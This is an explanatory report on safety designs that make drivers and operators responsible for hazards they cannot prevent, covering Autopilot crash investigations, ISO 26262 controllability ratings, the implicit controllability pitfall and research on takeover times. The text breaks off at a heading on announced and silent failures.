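# Making people responsible for hazardous events they cannot control: a safety failure in automated and AI systems

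## What it means to make a person responsible for an event they cannot control

Automated systems that can injure people usually have a person overseeing them, such as a driver, a pilot or a control room operator. The manufacturer's instructions, and often the law, make that person responsible for preventing an accident when the automation fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. Assigning this responsibility protects people only if the person can prevent the accident. In some designs the person has this responsibility but cannot fulfil it, because the warning comes too late, the machine's behaviour makes no sense to them, or the controls do not let them overrule it.

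In an ordinary road case, a driver supervises a car that steers itself and holds its speed on a motorway. The car does not slow down for a fire engine standing in its lane at the scene of an earlier crash. About a second before the collision, the system switches off and returns control to the driver. The car hits the fire engine, and the police name the driver as responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, examined sixteen crashes of this type in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). All involved Teslas running Autopilot, the company's steering and speed assistance, which on average gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Police tend to hold the driver responsible in such cases. After a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the Highway Patrol said that driver-assistance technology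 does not relieve drivers of responsibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. That driver reportedly said he had been asleep, and investigators had not confirmed that the system was on.

Some safety advocates read the late switch-off as an attempt to evade liability. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, gave a more innocent explanation in Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022): engineers normally cancel functions such as cruise control just before an impact and leave emergency braking active. The drivers also had more than the final second to react. Where video existed, NHTSA found that the scene ahead would have been visible for eight seconds on average. In the eleven crashes with further data, every driver had hands on the wheel and none took evasive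 action between two and five seconds before impact. Something other than a shortage of time went wrong in those crashes, and explaining it requires a few definitions.

### Hazards, duties and blame

A hazard is a source of harm, such as unwanted acceleration. A hazardous event is a hazard that occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone. Sudden acceleration harms nobody on an empty test track but may kill someone if the car is behind a queue at a pedestrian crossing, so a person's chance of preventing the harm depends on the situation as much as on the fault. A hazardous event can also occur without a fault. A car that fails to recognise a stationary fire engine may be working as built, at the limit of what it can detect. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mind the Gaps* that ISO 26262, the international functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers only hazards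 that arise from malfunctions.

"Responsible" has at least four meanings, and much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between them. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take the four from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility is a contribution to the outcome. Their test asks whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed to produce it. In the fire-engine crash, the driver's failure to brake passes the test, and so does the software's failure to detect the obstacle.
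- Role responsibility is a duty or task that comes with a position, such as the duty to watch the road.
- Moral responsibility is deserved blame. The person must have been able in practice to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.
- Legal responsibility is liability to punishment or to the payment of compensation.

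Moving from one of these senses of responsibility to another takes further argument. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for blame and liability but never sufficient, though the law has exceptions, such as an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. Having a duty is not sufficient either. A driver's duty to watch the road does not by itself establish what the driver deserves after a crash.

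They also propose tests for whether a duty was reasonable to assign. The duty should be clear, suited to the context, compatible with the person's other duties, and practically achievable with the abilities and support the person has. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The safety failure in this report is a duty that fails the last test because the design leaves the person unable to prevent the hazardous event they are responsible for preventing.

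For cars, the duty varies with the level of automation, on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the human must supervise at all times. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for. A Level 3 car can still issue a takeover request, a signal telling the human to resume control, when something fails or the domain ends. A Level 4 car cannot rely on a human to take over, so it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means reaching a safer state by itself, for instance by stopping. A Level 5 system has no limits on where and when it can drive.

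### What control requires

To control a hazardous event, a person must notice it, understand it, know which action would prevent or limit the harm, have time to act, and have the means and authority to do so. A person who lacks any one of these does not have control. A driver with ten seconds to act and good brakes lacks control if they don't know that the car has stopped steering, as does a driver who sees everything but has only half a second. If each of the five conditions held in nine out of ten emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent of emergencies (0.9 to the fifth power). Real conditions are not independent, since noticing late leaves less time to act, but the calculation shows how a safeguard that requires all five can be much less reliable than any one of them.

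The main issue in the Tesla crashes is whether drivers noticed the hazard. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it published *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which measured how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
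| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In 135 incidents for which investigators could identify the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers could have avoided many of these collisions. It also concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, since they crashed even though they had satisfied the system's own checks on their engagement. The drivers were therefore not helpless, but their inattention was not purely their own doing. Porter and colleagues observe that fault in such cases is often a matter of degree.

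Drivers can misunderstand the situation even when they are doing something. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers appear to have unintentionally switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control continued to hold the speed. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A driver who believes the car is still steering has no reason to steer. Drivers who do understand the situation may still not know how to respond. For example, they may realize that the car is accelerating by itself but not know that selecting neutral would cut power to the wheels.

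Time was shortest in a crash that killed three people in China in March 2025. The driver of a Xiaomi SU7 had switched on driver assistance at 116 km/h, or about 32 metres per second. CarNewsChina's *First fatal accident involving Xiaomi SU7 claims three lives on Chinese highway* (2025) reproduced the manufacturer's log, which records an obstacle warning at 10:44:24 pm. One second later the driver took over, turned the wheel and pressed the brake pedal to 31 per cent. The car hit a concrete barrier one to three seconds after that, so the driver noticed and acted but could not prevent the crash. However, the log comes from the company, and it also records a distraction warning and a hands-off warning earlier in the drive. It does not show when an attentive driver could first have seen the obstacle, which is when the available time began, regardless of when the car sounded its alert.

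A person may also lack the means or the authority to control the event. A remote operator without a brake command lacks the means, while one who has the command but cannot realistically use it to override the machine's output lacks the authority. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have identified this second problem.

### The responsibility–authority double bind

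In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed a hypothetical expert system of a type that developers were then building. The machine decides which data it needs, the human collects and enters them, and the machine offers a solution, which the human can accept or override. The human is responsible for the outcome. Woods doubted that the power to override gave the human much control in practice, because the user has taken little part in the reasoning and can only say yes or no. He expected some users to reject every solution and look for reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others would leave the decision to the machine whatever the circumstances, because the consequences of overriding it wrongly were too serious.

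He contrasted this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes on both the responsibility and the authority. He also quoted a description of chip designers whose layout program did the job by itself but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who was supposed to finish the work had full authority over those wires, but did not know why the program had placed anything where it had and so had to think the problem through again from the beginning.

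Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the double bind more narrowly, as a role without sufficient authority to control the processes that lead to the outcome. They give it as one of several reasons why a person's duty may not match their influence. An operator may also have the authority but be unable to use it because the system is opaque, or may act freely but change very little because chance and the machine's behaviour mostly determine the result.

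Douer and Meyer's model measures this influence. In the simplest version, a machine classifies an object as a target or as noise, and a human who sees the classification decides whether to engage. If Y is the machine's classification, X is the human's choice, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, then the human's share of causal responsibility is H(X|Y)/H(X). This is the fraction of uncertainty about the human's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. If the machine detects targets far better than the human can, and both weigh errors in the same way, a rational human follows the machine. Y then predicts X, and the ratio falls towards zero, even though the human makes every decision. If the human is by far the better detector, the ratio rises towards one. The model leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so it does not cover the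 driver with one second left, but it does show that a person can have the formal right to decide and almost no influence over the outcome.

### How this differs from a responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers have written more about a related problem, the responsibility gap, which Burton and colleagues define as a case where nobody meets the normal conditions for blame. Manufacturers, operators and users may all have helped to cause the harm, but none had the kind of control that would make them deserve blame. A liability gap is the financial counterpart, in which the injured carry the loss themselves. The failure described here differs from a responsibility gap because somebody has been named as responsible, usually well before the accident, but that person is either the wrong one or only one of several people who should be responsible.

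A responsibility gap and a misplaced duty can occur together. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes how the difficulty of holding developers to account leaves the human operator to absorb the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position. A duty can also be misplaced where there is no gap. Tesla, as the designer, controlled part of the risk because its engineers could change how Autopilot monitored drivers, and the company eventually did so. Some writers see a benefit in responsibility gaps because they spare individuals unfair blame. Ryan and colleagues argue that the gaps should still be examined, because unclear responsibilities expose people to such blame and keep organisations from learning.

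### Why it is a safety hazard as well as an injustice

Blaming a person for something they could not prevent is unfair, which is reason enough to object. Assigning them the responsibility also makes accidents more likely, even before anyone is blamed.

One way to make a person responsible for an event is to assume in the safety analysis that they will prevent the harm. Developers of a hazardous system typically produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ryan and colleagues list manual intervention among the risk reductions that form part of such a case. If a hazardous event occurs once in 100,000 hours and the analysts assume that drivers will prevent the harm nine times out of ten, they will expect harm once in a million hours. If drivers can prevent none of it, the true rate is ten times higher, and the estimate can be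 wrong even when nothing in the machine breaks. Road-vehicle standards include this kind of judgement in a rating called controllability.

The assumption can also change what engineers build. Burton and colleagues note that highly automated cars need more reliable components because no driver is there to switch the system off when hardware fails. This implies that a car with a driver can use less reliable ones. But if the driver cannot respond to a failure in time, they cannot make up for the weaker component. Redundancy costs money, so a manufacturer has some reason to rely on the driver instead. *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, by three NASA engineers, Morris, Maddalon and Miner, compares this to moral hazard in insurance, where people take greater risks because someone else will bear the cost. An owner who fields an autonomous system without accepting full responsibility for its failures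 shifts the risk to others. The engineers call their paper speculative, and it describes incentives without measuring how often companies act on them.

After an accident, attention goes to the person who was nearest. Porter and colleagues warn that singling out frontline operators hides the contribution of people and institutions further upstream. Retraining, dismissing or prosecuting the operator leaves the next one with the same design. Public discussion also tends to focus on the operator. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey that ranked motorists' misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-vehicle features above mechanical problems. Misuse may well be common, but calling it misuse does not rule out that the design contributed.

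Investigators can resist the tendency to blame the driver. NHTSA stated in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a vehicle defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its models equipped with Autopilot, conceding that in some circumstances the system's controls may be insufficient for a feature that needs constant human supervision. The earliest crash on NHTSA's list happened in January 2018, almost six years earlier.

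## How safety analyses count on human intervention

Carmakers decide how far to rely on the driver when their engineers rate the hazardous events that a new system could cause. For electrical and electronic systems, they usually use the risk assessment in ISO 26262, first published in 2011, which uses a judgement about drivers to set the required level of engineering effort.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

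The engineers start from a malfunction, such as a loss of automatic steering, and pair it with driving situations in which it could hurt someone. They then rate each pairing on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is the probability of being in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high). Controllability, rated from C0 to C3, is the likelihood that the driver, passengers or people near the vehicle can avoid the harm by reacting in time.

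An annex to the standard gives percentages for the controllability classes. In C2, at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm, according to the definition quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The threshold for C1 is 99 per cent.

| Class | Description | Share of people usually able to avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
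| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

The classes are coarse. An event that eight drivers in ten could handle gets the same C3 as an event that nobody could handle.

The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Below A is QM, for quality management, where the manufacturer's ordinary quality procedures are enough. The standard gives the result in a lookup table, but for classes numbered one and above, the sum of the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Moving an event from C3 to C2 therefore lowers the level as much as showing that the dangerous situation is one class rarer.

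### What one rating is worth

Suppose the automatic steering fails at 120 km/h and the car drifts towards a concrete pillar beside the road. The crash could be fatal, so the severity is S3. A typical car spends more than a tenth of its operating time at that speed, so the exposure is E4. With these two ratings fixed, the ASIL depends only on the controllability.

| Rating | Assumption about drivers | ASIL | What drops out compared with the row above |
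|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% can avoid the crash | D | Nothing |
| C2 | At least 90% can | C | Software analysis goes from highly recommended to optional |
| C1 | At least 99% can | B | The more complex validation and verification requirements for C and D |

The last column follows EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*. Engineers must still calculate the probability of hardware failures at ASIL B, but not at A, one level lower. The ASIL also determines how thoroughly they test the software's internal logic.

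The steering system is the same in every row. Monkhouse (2022) explains in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that ASIL has two meanings. Early in a project it is the risk of a hazardous event, and later it is how rigorously engineers must design the parts. The two are linked by the safety goal, a top-level requirement such as preventing an unexpected loss of steering, which inherits the ASIL of the event it addresses.

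In 2018 NHTSA published an analysis of a generic lane-centring system that shows how much a safety rating can depend on the driver. The analysts rated an unexpected loss of the system at B for a Level 2 car with an attentive driver and at D if the driver was inattentive. They rated the two cases separately because reports suggested that some Level 2 drivers were not paying attention despite the warnings in the owner's manual. Reported reaction times also ranged from about 0.7 seconds for a steering response to around ten seconds for a driver's attention to return to the road. A car qualified for the lower rating only if its design kept the driver engaged.

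Having an attentive driver did not lower the rating for every failure. The analysts assigned D at every level of automation when the system actively steered the car out of its lane. The rating can also depend on the rest of the car. A sideways pull caused by the brakes may receive a lower ASIL than one caused by the steering, because the driver can still steer against it.

### Where the controllability rating comes from

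Controllability ratings mostly come from expert judgement. Monkhouse describes specialists who combine their knowledge of a system with their experience of how vehicles handle. She considers this workable in an industry that has changed its products slowly and has kept much the same steering wheel and pedals for a century. European researchers in the DRIVE projects of the early 1990s sorted failures into five classes of controllability, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable". The CAST project then used vehicle simulation to test whether less controllable failures were more likely to end in an accident, and its results correlated with experts' desk-based ratings. Aviation standards also classify failures partly by the crew's ability to cope.

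The judgements depend on assumptions that engineers seldom write down. Monkhouse identifies three: that the driver is always in control of the vehicle and responsible for it, that the driver is therefore aware of the surroundings, and that a failed system can safely switch itself off. These assumptions are reasonable when the driver is steering by hand. With lane centring on, the driver may not be paying attention to the traffic, and a system that switches itself off may leave nobody steering.

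The standard gives engineers limited help in checking such assumptions. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) points out that the standard's annex lists example situations and the driver behaviour that would avoid harm in each, but is less clear about how to build evidence for a chosen rating. Two teams could rate the same failure differently and have no agreed way to decide between the ratings.

### The arithmetic of an over-optimistic claim

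Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a test vehicle and the person supervising it as one combined system. Its failures include the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor does not put the failure right. This gives a simple formula:

residual risk = failure rate × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the human prevents the harm, and the failure rate includes only failures that would hurt someone if the human did nothing. Suppose such failures occur once in 10,000 hours and the analysts assume in the safety case that p is 99 per cent. They will expect harm once in a million hours. If p is really 50 per cent, harm occurs once in 20,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

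However often the machine fails, the analysis understates the risk by a factor of (1 − true p) divided by (1 − claimed p), which in this case is 0.5 divided by 0.01, or 50. This factor grows as the claim approaches 100 per cent. With a true value of 50 per cent, a claim of 90 per cent understates the risk by a factor of 5, and a claim of 99.9 per cent by a factor of 500. Near 100 per cent, even a small error in the claim matters. If the claim is 99 per cent and the true value is 98 per cent, the risk is double the estimate.

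ISO 26262 classes 99 per cent controllability as C1 and 50 per cent as C3. For the steering failure above, the engineers would have built the system to level B when it needed level D. The less rigorous design may then fail more often, and the driver would control fewer of the failures than the engineers assumed.

The value of p can also change as the machine improves. Koopman and Osyk observe that supervision gets harder as automation matures. Suppose developers cut the failure rate to a tenth, but supervisors who used to prevent 99 per cent of the harm now prevent 90 per cent. The residual risk is unchanged, because the decline in supervision cancels the improvement in the machine.

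Koopman and Osyk set three conditions for a credible safety case for supervised road tests. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor must deal with the failures adequately, and the pattern of failures must be one that a human can supervise effectively.

### The implicit controllability pitfall

A safety analysis can still assume a human driver after automation has replaced the driver. Phil Koopman, with Aaron Kane and Jen Black, described this mistake in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019). It typically arises when a company fits a self-driving system to an existing car. The carmaker has assumed that a competent driver will deal with certain failures of the brakes, lights or engine, and may therefore have built those parts to a lower integrity level. The self-driving system has to do everything the carmaker expected of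 the driver, but its designers may not know what that was.

Koopman and his co-authors list interventions they had noted or experienced themselves. Drivers press hard on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails. They control the car after a tyre bursts, pump the brakes themselves when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road, and stop the car by starlight after the headlights go out.

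Suppose the carmaker rated a loss of brake assistance as C1, because almost anyone can press the brake pedal harder, and built the part to ASIL B. If the self-driving system cannot do this, the same event becomes C3, and the part should have met ASIL D. Every component may still conform to ISO 26262 as its maker applied it, but the safety case for the whole vehicle is insufficient.

To avoid the pitfall, the company must obtain the carmaker's controllability assumptions or reverse engineer them. It must then show that the automation can do what the driver would have done, or argue for safety in some other way. Where the assumptions are unavailable, Koopman and his co-authors recommend that engineers both analyse systematically how each vehicle component can fail and treat defects reported in comparable production cars as possible in their own. Examples include uncommanded acceleration and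 a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction. Even then, they expect engineers to struggle to decide whether they can safely assume that the vehicle will handle its worst malfunctions without help from the automation.

A manufacturer can make a similar mistake when a person is still in the driving seat, for example by adding lane centring but keeping controllability ratings that assumed the driver was steering. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability in automated vehicles, so they assumed the most cautious rating, C3, throughout for Levels 4 and 5.

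### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448, a newer standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, as with the undetected fire engine. It applies to automation Levels 1 to 5. The causes of hazardous behaviour it covers include a mismatch between what the system does and what the human expects, so the analysis should include a driver's mistaken belief that the car is still steering.

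Under ISO 21448, however, engineers still classify the risk using the scales in ISO 26262, including controllability. Monkhouse warns that reasoning about risk becomes complex once a person and a machine share the driving. ISO 21448 adds an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable, for example as a number of incidents per hour. Developers must confirm through testing and other checks that the system meets it. If a system can meet the criterion only with the driver's help, those checks need to establish that the driver provides that help.

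UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. Koopman was its principal technical contributor, according to TRB's *Safety Case Considerations For Scenario-Based Assurance*. The standard lets developers choose their design methods but requires a safety case supported by evidence, including evidence about what happens when the main driving function fails. A developer who counts on a remote operator to step in would therefore need evidence that the operator can do so, and a controllability class that experts chose for an ordinary driver would not be enough.

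### Rating the vehicle's own fallback

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes applying the logic of controllability to the machine when a vehicle has no driver. Several of the researchers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They replace the driver's reaction with transferability, the vehicle's ability to pass control from its main driving function to a backup that reaches a safer state in time. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly how long a fault can persist before it leads to a hazardous event.

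Four fallback classes, T0 to T3, mirror C0 to C3. At T0, a fully redundant backup takes over without interruption. At T1, the fallback is reliable but limited, and the vehicle might pull onto the hard shoulder. At T2, the fallback works only under some conditions, and the vehicle may stop in its lane. At T3, the vehicle has no working fallback. Developers must state the type of fault and the driving conditions each class is based on, how long the vehicle took to detect the fault and reach safety, where it stopped, and how often it succeeded. They must base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, so that a few successes by chance are not enough for a good rating.

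The most useful part of the proposal is a comparison between the fallback that designers intended and the one that tests support:

gap = achievable class − designed class

Higher classes are worse, so a positive gap means the vehicle does worse than its developers claimed. Suppose they claim T1 for a truck because it can reach the hard shoulder after a steering fault. Where parked vehicles block the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2. The gap is 1, and the developers must qualify their claim, test further or restrict the truck to roads where the claim holds. A gap of 2 or more makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless they change the design or the operational design domain. A similar comparison would be useful for human drivers, whose assigned duty often exceeds what they can do.

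The proposal includes a second scale, predictability, for how well pedestrians and other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behaviour. Poor predictability worsens the combined rating by one or two classes. Shinde and colleagues also prohibit double-counting, with a narrow exception. Without this rule, a team could cite the fallback to lower an event from C3 to C1, reducing the required ASIL from D to B, and then cite the same fallback as the safeguard that satisfies B.

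Shinde and colleagues report no trial of the method. They describe their rule for combining the two scales as illustrative and leave the numerical thresholds to future calibration. The effect on the ASIL is unclear. The combined rating goes into the usual lookup table, where a better class corresponds to a lower ASIL, but they say they do not propose to relax any ASIL because of this rating.

They also acknowledge that the number of tests limits confidence in a high success rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fallback works at least 99 per cent of the time, engineers would need about 300 independent tests without a failure. For a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent, they would need about 3,000. Since each claim applies only to a stated type of fault and set of conditions, the total number of tests could become very large.

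### When credit for human intervention is legitimate

Engineers can rate some events below C3, because drivers correct some failures reliably and a design can make this easier. Monkhouse gives the example of unwanted acceleration. Software in a modern car continuously compares the torque the driver requests through the pedal with an estimate of the torque the engine is delivering. Engineers can set a limit, for instance that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. If the software detects a dangerous discrepancy, it restricts the engine or shuts it down.

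During that second, the car gains 5.4 km/h and travels 75 centimetres further than the driver intended. A driver who is already regulating the speed can notice the surge, lift their foot and brake. Relying on the driver is reasonable here because the engineers chose the limit with drivers' likely response in mind, and the software keeps the surge within it. The same evidence would no longer support relying on the driver if the software allowed much stronger acceleration, or if the driver had handed over control of the speed earlier.

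A manufacturer that counts on human intervention in its safety analysis needs evidence that the system's users intervene in time, in the state the system leaves them in. This evidence can come from trials with drivers or records from cars already on the road. An instruction to supervise the system at all times is not evidence that drivers will intervene in time, because it only assigns them the duty.

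## How much time a person needs to take over

Drivers, pilots and control room operators can prevent an accident only if they act before it becomes unavoidable. Whether they can depends on two durations. Available time runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the last moment at which action still prevents the harm. Takeover time runs from the same sign to the moment the person begins an effective action. To have control, a person needs

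takeover time ≤ available time

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) under automation. A stationary vehicle comes into view 120 m ahead, and the automation does not react. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs v²/2a, or about 56 m, to stop. That leaves 64 m before braking must begin, which the car covers in about 2.1 seconds. In general:

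available time = (sight distance − v²/2a) / v

Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer. If the median is 2.5 seconds and the log standard deviation is 0.5, about 37 per cent of drivers brake in time. The median driver brakes less than half a second too late and hits the vehicle at 48 km/h.

The same formula gives the share of drivers who would brake in time at other speeds and sight distances.

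| Speed | Visible from 80 m | 120 m | 160 m | 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 58% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 20% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 1% | 37% | 74% | 90% |
| 35 m/s (126 km/h) | Under 1% | 8% | 46% | 75% |

Higher speed reduces the available time because the car covers the distance sooner and needs more distance to stop. At 30 m/s, drivers would have to see the vehicle from about 200 m away for 90 per cent of them to stop in time, the threshold for controllability class C2. For 99 per cent to stop in time, as C1 requires, they would have to see it from almost 300 m away.

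The example leaves out steering, which may still avoid a crash when it is too late to brake, if the next lane is free. It also assumes that drivers react equally fast no matter how much time they have, which experiments contradict.

Much of the research uses a different quantity, the time budget, which typically runs from the takeover request until the car reaches the obstacle or the limit of its automation. A budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h puts the obstacle 233 m away. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 69 m of that, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to react and still stop in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calls the time budget minus the takeover time the "takeover buffer" and treats a negative buffer as hazardous. A positive buffer can still be too short for the manoeuvre. The review also describes a stricter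 measure, by Marberger and colleagues, that subtracts the manoeuvre time too.

A car could check while driving whether the driver has enough time to take over. The control scheme in *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* adds up the time a driver needs to react, resume control and stabilise the vehicle. If the total exceeds the time left before the car gets too close to the hazard, the system escalates its warning and acts itself, for instance by braking.

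### From noticing to acting

Takeover time has five stages. The person notices a sign of trouble, looks at the scene, understands what is happening, chooses a response and acts. The stages can overlap. For example, a driver may reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

Researchers disagree about which moment ends the takeover time. Some measure until the driver is physically ready to steer or brake. Liang and colleagues measure until the first conscious input, which experimenters usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. They prefer this because the time drivers need to position their hands and feet varies little between situations, possibly because the movement is largely a reflex.

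Having their hands on the wheel does not show that drivers understand the situation. They may not know that the lane ahead is blocked or whether the next one is free. In the Tesla crashes with emergency vehicles described earlier, drivers had their hands on the wheel and took no evasive action. Studies summarised in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but greater awareness did not always shorten the takeover time, especially in complex situations. Turning the wheel is also imperfect evidence, because a startled driver can turn it by more than 2 degrees without understanding the situation.

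### What the experiments have measured

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times for different experimental conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 seconds, when participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign, to 19.79 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown in which to take over.

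Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one study with another.

| Comparison within studies | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
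| Takeover request compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The effect of a handheld device suggests that moving the body can take a substantial part of the takeover time. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the request to take over. The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age, which may be because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other activities.

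The effect of the time budget is harder to interpret, because drivers who have more time take longer to take over. Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern in an earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. With budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports an experiment on planned takeovers, such as those needed when leaving a motorway. The researchers asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, either while monitoring the system or while reading a newspaper. Drivers took substantially longer than in published experiments on urgent takeovers, and they responded more slowly and less consistently when reading.

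Zhang and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers who are not in a hurry check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before taking over. A driver who is slow in a planned takeover may therefore still be fast enough in an emergency. But a short warning may be inadequate even when drivers respond to it quickly, because they may skip checks that would have made the response safer. Engineers who want to rely on drivers to handle a particular hazardous event need measurements from situations of similar urgency.

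### A fast response can be a poor one

Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Researchers assess takeover quality by measures such as peak acceleration, lane deviation and the smallest time to collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier findings that takeover time alone is not enough to judge safety, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well drivers respond.

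This helps explain why researchers recommend time budgets much longer than the average takeover time. In experiments compiled by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times were mostly between 2 and 3.5 seconds, but the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. One of these experiments tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. The researchers recommended 15 seconds, although mean takeover times stayed below 3.5 seconds with every budget.

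The recommendations are not directly comparable, because some researchers looked for the amount of time that made takeovers safe and efficient, while others studied how much time drivers preferred. Extra time stops helping at some point. Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

It is less clear which mental states lead to a good takeover. Two studies reviewed in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that greater awareness of the situation did not reliably reduce collision risk or produce smoother manoeuvres. One also found that mental stress made takeovers worse. A driver who knows what is happening may still be too overloaded to respond well.

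### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Engineers cannot work out from the mean takeover time alone how many drivers will take over too late to avoid a crash. Suppose that drivers in two designs take 2.7 seconds on average to take over and have 5 seconds to do it. If takeover times are lognormal, with a log standard deviation of 0.3 in the first design and 0.7 in the second, about 1 per cent of drivers are too late in the first and about 11 per cent in the second. The second design has more late drivers even though its median driver is faster, at 2.1 seconds compared with 2.6.

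Real takeover times have a long tail. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, measured planned takeovers in a simulator and on a motorway.

| Setting | Drivers | Median | Interquartile range | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 26 | 4.56 s | 1.63 s | 1.97 s | 25.75 s |
| Motorway | 12 | 3.08 s | 1.16 s | 1.21 s | 15.41 s |

In both settings, the slowest takeover took about five times as long as the median. These drivers were under no pressure, so the longest times do not show what would happen in an emergency.

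Eriksson and colleagues recommend that designers accommodate drivers from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as is common when fitting products to body sizes. This is clearly better than designing for the average, but it still leaves too little time for one takeover in twenty. A design that allows just enough time for the 95th percentile could support a C2 rating but not C1.

Existing data are a poor guide to such extreme percentiles. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had only about 20 participants, and the reported means leave out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower mean times tended to have more variable times, with a correlation of 0.82, so the mean gives some indication of the tail. However, they caution that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot be used to estimate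 the likelihood of a crash or to set a generally safe time budget.

### Announced and silent failures

Some failures come with a takeover request. Others are silent, and the person must first discover that anything is wrong.

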